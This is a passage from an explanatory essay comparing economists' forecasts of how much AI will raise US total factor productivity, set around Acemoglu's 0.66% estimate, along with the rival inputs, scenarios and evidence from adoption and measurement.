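That is close to Acemoglu's 27%, but his calculation assumes that AI brings a fixed saving, based on experiments from the early 2020s. In Jones and Tonetti's account, the saving starts near zero and keeps growing, so newly automated tasks matter more after the ten years than during them. The initial saving could be larger if AI is already much cheaper than workers when companies adopt it.

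Jones and Tonetti calculate that 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had improved as they did but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. The tasks left to workers would have become bottlenecks, or "weak links." Deepening and new automation therefore depend on each other, and counting only one can understate the total.

Jones and Tonetti's projections are still far below the fastest forecasts. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060. These figures are preliminary and depend on ChatGPT's rough estimates of which tasks firms had automated in each period.

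### New tasks and products

Acemoglu concedes that useful new tasks could add more than all the savings in existing tasks. He leaves them out partly because they are hard to measure and the exposure studies do not include them. He also does not expect many soon, because AI companies are concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data. His third reason is that larger benefits may require new institutions and policies. He would like companies to develop tools that give electricians, nurses and teachers reliable information for difficult problems, which he thinks could increase productivity much more.

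Tabarrok objects that Acemoglu estimates the effects of harmful new tasks but not of useful ones, without evidence that the harmful ones will predominate. Cowen considers new products one of the main benefits of AI, as they are of international trade, and gives the example of Character.ai, a service for talking with AI characters. People cannot buy a product at any price before it exists, so its arrival can be worth much more to them than a small price cut on something they already buy. Cowen adds that AI may drive the least productive firms out of business, which would raise average productivity even if no surviving firm improved.

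The point about weak firms is directly relevant to TFP. The argument about new products is partly about welfare, because GDP counts what people spend on a product, not how much they enjoy it. A free chatbot that millions of people like may greatly increase welfare but hardly change measured TFP. This argument therefore weakens Acemoglu's conclusions about welfare more than his productivity forecast. But new products that businesses use can raise output directly, and an estimate based on a list of existing tasks misses them.

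### Science and the ten-year limit

Acemoglu sets science aside in one sentence, saying that large advances like DeepMind's work on proteins and new crystal structures "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame." Tabarrok thinks science could be the most important channel because better research can also improve AI.

Cowen questions both the exclusion and the time limit. He asks where science ends and ordinary productivity growth begins, since better software engineering could count as either and was already under way in 2024. He also argues that the paper will have been misleading if large gains arrive in years 10 to 15, even if its ten-year forecast is correct. A forecast needs an end date, and Acemoglu states his clearly, but if AI's benefits arrive late, a small gain by year ten is a poor measure of its total effect.

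In mathematics, large advances came in much less than ten years. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). If Acemoglu's sentence is about discoveries, it was too pessimistic.

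A proof about waves does not lower any company's costs, and even in applied fields a new idea must be tested, developed and adopted before it raises productivity. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 US and UK scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026). They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and only about 25% a shrinking one. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones expects such bottlenecks to delay the large gains, because people must still make decisions such as which hypothesis to test.

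Yet even a small increase in productivity growth would be large next to 0.66%. TFP in the US private business sector grew by about 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti. If AI raised that rate by a tenth for only the last five years of the decade, TFP would be 0.6% higher at the end of it. Leaving out science is therefore reasonable only if nearly all of its benefits take about ten years or more to reach the economy. That is plausible for new drugs, which need years of clinical trials, but much less so for better algorithms, which companies can start using within months.

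## Other inputs, other answers, and the record so far

Acemoglu's formula gives a very different answer with other inputs. Two months after he circulated his draft, Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used it to calculate a TFP gain of 6.8% over ten years, about ten times his. Philippe Aghion later shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, and Simon Bunel was at the Bank of France. Their calculation is:

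0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068, or 6.8%

That is 0.68 percentage points a year.

### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Aghion and Bunel put the exposed share at 60%, a US figure from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated occupations by the abilities they require instead of rating individual tasks. The same method gives 68% for the United Kingdom, while the task-based studies that Aghion and Bunel cite give 18.5% and 19.9%. The two kinds of measure are not interchangeable here because the formula multiplies the exposed share by a saving per task, and AI may have many of the abilities a job requires without saving time on most of its tasks.

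Acemoglu's 23% for the profitable share describes the early 2020s, so Aghion and Bunel sought a figure for the coming decade. They applied an estimated 22% annual fall in computing costs to Svanberg and colleagues' projections for vision systems, which gives about 50% after ten years. That may be about right for AI that firms can buy ready-made, but cheaper computing alone does not establish it, because engineering makes up most of the cost of a custom system.

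Their labor cost saving of 40% is the average of three experiments. One is the programming experiment that Acemoglu left out. For customer support, they used 25% instead of 14% because agents' gains grew over their first months with the assistant. They took labor's share of costs, 0.57, from Acemoglu's draft, before he lowered it to 0.535.

Aghion and Bunel also give ranges for the first three inputs: 18.5% to 68%, 23% to 80%, and 27% to 40%. The low ends yield 0.07 points a year, which is Acemoglu's result, and the high ends yield 1.24. Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 their median estimate, but it is the product of their preferred inputs.

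Their exposed share is 3.0 times Acemoglu's, their profitable share 2.2 times, their labor cost saving 1.5 times and their labor share 1.07 times. Because these ratios multiply to about 10.3, their logarithms add up, and each one's part of the sum measures how much that input contributes to the gap:

1.10 + 0.78 + 0.39 + 0.06 = 2.33

The exposed share accounts for 47% of the disagreement and the profitable share for 33%, so about four fifths of it is over how many tasks AI will affect. The labor cost saving, which most experiments on AI measure, accounts for only 17%, so more experiments of that kind would do little to resolve it.

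Aghion and Bunel support their result with a historical comparison. Labor productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% in the 1920s, as electricity spread through factories. In the United States it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% as digital technology spread after 1995. If AI has similar effects, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. But these figures include gains from added capital, which TFP excludes, and both examples are technologies that did eventually raise growth.

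### Three scenarios to 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, but for a shorter period, from 2024 to the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper. It is part of the AI company Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in what people expect from AI. Korinek, Jones and colleagues present the views in the paper as their own. Their lowest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, and they attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

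Korinek and colleagues replace the profitable share with a diffusion share, the fraction of the work in affected tasks that people or firms actually do with AI. They use log cost savings of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80, which correspond to cost reductions of 26%, 36% and 55%. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, shows their inputs beside the earlier ones and lets users enter their own.

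| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues: modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed or affected tasks | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Profitable or diffusion share | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Labor cost saving | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labor's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
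| Points per year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

Multiplying the percentages in the last three columns gives lower totals than the table shows, because the model uses logarithms. The modest scenario has almost the same TFP gain as Acemoglu's estimate, but over six years instead of ten.

The values for 2030 are assumptions, but Korinek and colleagues based the starting values on data. They estimated from usage records for Anthropic's model Claude that AI affected 14% of tasks in mid-2026. They set the diffusion share at 10%, well below the 18% of firms that used AI in late 2025, because those firms used it for few tasks. With the modest scenario's saving, these values imply that AI had already raised TFP by about 0.25%, more than a third of what Acemoglu expects in ten years. The extreme scenario requires the diffusion share to rise sixfold in three and a half years.

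GDP grows much more than TFP in the higher scenarios. In the substantial scenario, GDP is 8.3% higher than it would be without AI, mainly because firms add machines and computing to do the automated work, which makes the capital stock 13.8% larger. Faster research contributes little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, it raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6%, though Korinek and colleagues think this is probably a lower bound because their model omits some of the ways AI could speed up its own development.

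### Adoption, industry links and Claude conversations

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, adds a timeline for adoption. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon assumes that generative AI will spread roughly as personal computers, the internet and cloud computing did. In this projection, AI's contribution to annual TFP growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of about 0.2 in 2032, then declines. AI raises the level of TFP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, so only about two fifths of the gain by 2075 comes in the first decade.

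Arnon keeps Acemoglu's profitable share of 23% and starts with a similar labor cost saving, 25%, but doubles the exposed share to 40% because of a detail in the exposure ratings. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories by how much of the work AI could do, and gave the categories evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. The middle category, in which AI could do 50% to 90% of the work, got a score of 0.5. Acemoglu read this score as 50% of the work and excluded the whole category, so he counted only tasks in which AI could do at least 90% of the work.

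If Arnon is right, the low exposed share comes from a misreading of the scores, not from a judgment about AI. Correcting the misreading would raise Acemoglu's estimated TFP gain to 1.3% with his other inputs unchanged. AI might save less on the added tasks than on the others, but 27% is already a cautious estimate of the savings on tasks that AI could do almost entirely.

Filippucci, Gal and Schief at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, take account of links between industries. If AI makes accounting cheaper, for example, every company that buys accounting services also benefits. Korinek and colleagues say the OECD figures are of the same order as those in their own modest scenario.

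Anthropic has published a much higher estimate based on conversations with Claude. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing the two estimates, puts Anthropic's at 0.7 to 1.8 points a year and notes that both use the same accounting framework. One large difference is the time savings. According to Korinek and colleagues, the conversations imply a gain of 1.6 in log productivity, a fivefold rise that is equivalent to 80% less time per task.

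That is probably too high for the economy as a whole. A failed attempt saves no time, so correcting for failures lowers the result. People also tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well. Peter McCrory, who helped estimate the 1.6, also co-wrote the three scenarios, which start from a gain only about a quarter as large, based on field trials and leading firms.

### The discussants

Acemoglu presented his draft in April 2024 to a panel organized by *Economic Policy*, where Benoît Cœuré of France's competition authority asked what could make the gain even smaller. Cœuré (2024) warned in *“The simple macroeconomics of transformative AI” by Daron Acemoglu* that a few large technology companies control the data, computing and cloud services that AI developers need. These companies could use this power to overcharge customers or make it costly to switch providers, which would slow adoption.

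Higher AI prices would lower the profitable share in the formula. So far prices have fallen steeply, but customers could still become dependent on one provider and pay more later. Cœuré was more optimistic about competition among companies that adapt AI to particular uses.

*Economic Policy* printed his comments in 2025 with those of the economist David Hémous. In *David Hémous discussion of: The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Hémous (2025) emphasizes how uncertain the predictions are. He points to the speed of adoption and to two effects of AI that Acemoglu leaves out, those on innovation and on tasks that machines already do.

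### Adoption so far

Slow adoption was one of Acemoglu's reasons for calling 0.66% an upper bound. Arnon cites a survey in which 26.4% of US workers used generative AI at work in the second half of 2024, a somewhat faster start than earlier technologies had. But most firms use AI lightly or not at all, according to a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*.

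Executives at typical US firms also describe wide but shallow adoption in a survey by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), *AI, Productivity, and Work*. They perceive productivity gains, but the measured gains are smaller. The gains seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. If that holds more widely, a formula that counts only cost savings misses much of AI's benefit to firms.

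### What the productivity data can show

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years.

Economists disagree about whether AI has contributed to recent productivity growth. Fortune (2026) described the two sides in February. Erik Brynjolfsson, a coauthor of the customer support study, argued that the effect had become visible, because the government had cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept growing. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the data on employment, productivity or inflation.

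Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* that Goldman Sachs, whose forecast for AI was much higher than Acemoglu's, found no such relationship across the economy. It found gains of about 30% in two specific uses. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the overall effect is small so far, though they think large and lasting effects are likely. Their main evidence against Brynjolfsson's reading is that productivity growth mostly picked up before generative AI spread.

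An effect of 0.066 points a year would be too small to detect in such data even if Acemoglu were exactly right. Suppose TFP growth in a typical year differs from its average by one percentage point. Over ten years these fluctuations partly cancel out, but the average is still uncertain by about 0.3 points, five times the effect. By the usual statistical standard, distinguishing Acemoglu's effect from zero would take nearly 1,000 years of data, even if everyone knew how fast TFP would have grown without AI.

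Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points would take about nine years to detect in aggregate data, while the extreme scenario's 2.1 points would take only about one. Aggregate data can therefore rule out the largest forecasts fairly soon, but they cannot confirm Acemoglu's.

Revisions make small effects even harder to find. The revision to the 2025 job figures equaled about 0.25% of US employment, so it changed measured output per worker by about four times Acemoglu's estimate of AI's annual effect. The national accounts also have no separate entry for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, estimated its effect indirectly from industry data. Their main model linked AI to higher productivity, but the result depended on the model's setup.

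### Data centers, GDP and TFP

Spending on data centers can raise GDP without raising TFP. Construction and domestically made equipment count as investment, and so add to GDP, before anyone uses the data center to save work. Imported chips also count as investment, but the national accounts subtract them as imports. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) examines how the accounts record AI investment and production.

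A finished data center adds to the country's capital, which raises output but not TFP. If the capital stock grows by 1% and capital earns 43% of income, GDP and output per hour both rise by 0.43%, while TFP stays the same. So AI investment can increase the official productivity figure even if AI has not yet made any of its users more productive.

### Acemoglu in 2026

Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate. In June 2026 he expected a TFP gain of about 0.55% over the next decade and a GDP gain of 1% to 1.5% (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He thought firms would profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term, and still objected that most studies of AI and productivity cover easy, well-defined tasks.

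He also said that truly large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which can match people at most tasks). That depends on what counts as large. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, people and firms use AI for only 12% of the economy's work by 2030, yet the TFP gain is more than five times what Acemoglu expects in a decade.

In a July essay, *Will AI Replace Workers?*, which Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese, he predicted that AI would fully replace less than 5% of work over the next ten years. He compared AI to speech recognition, which shows that a technical breakthrough can take decades to become useful. The program Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95% accuracy in 1997, but consumers gained little over the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems. But generative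 AI has already spread much further, and about a quarter of US workers used it at work within roughly two years of ChatGPT's release.

Despite his low productivity estimate, Acemoglu called AI "potentially very important and transformative" in a public exchange with the economist Joshua Gans in October. Gans (2026) collected the exchange in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*.

In a July interview with the Washington Post, quoted by MIT News, Acemoglu said there had been "an acceleration" in AI progress around the start of 2026. He described AI agents, which carry out multi-step work on their own, as much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks. He made his June estimate after that acceleration, so he evidently does not expect it to change the ten-year total much. But his calculation already counts many such tasks as easy to learn, and if agents save more than 27% of the labor in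 them, his formula gives a higher figure.
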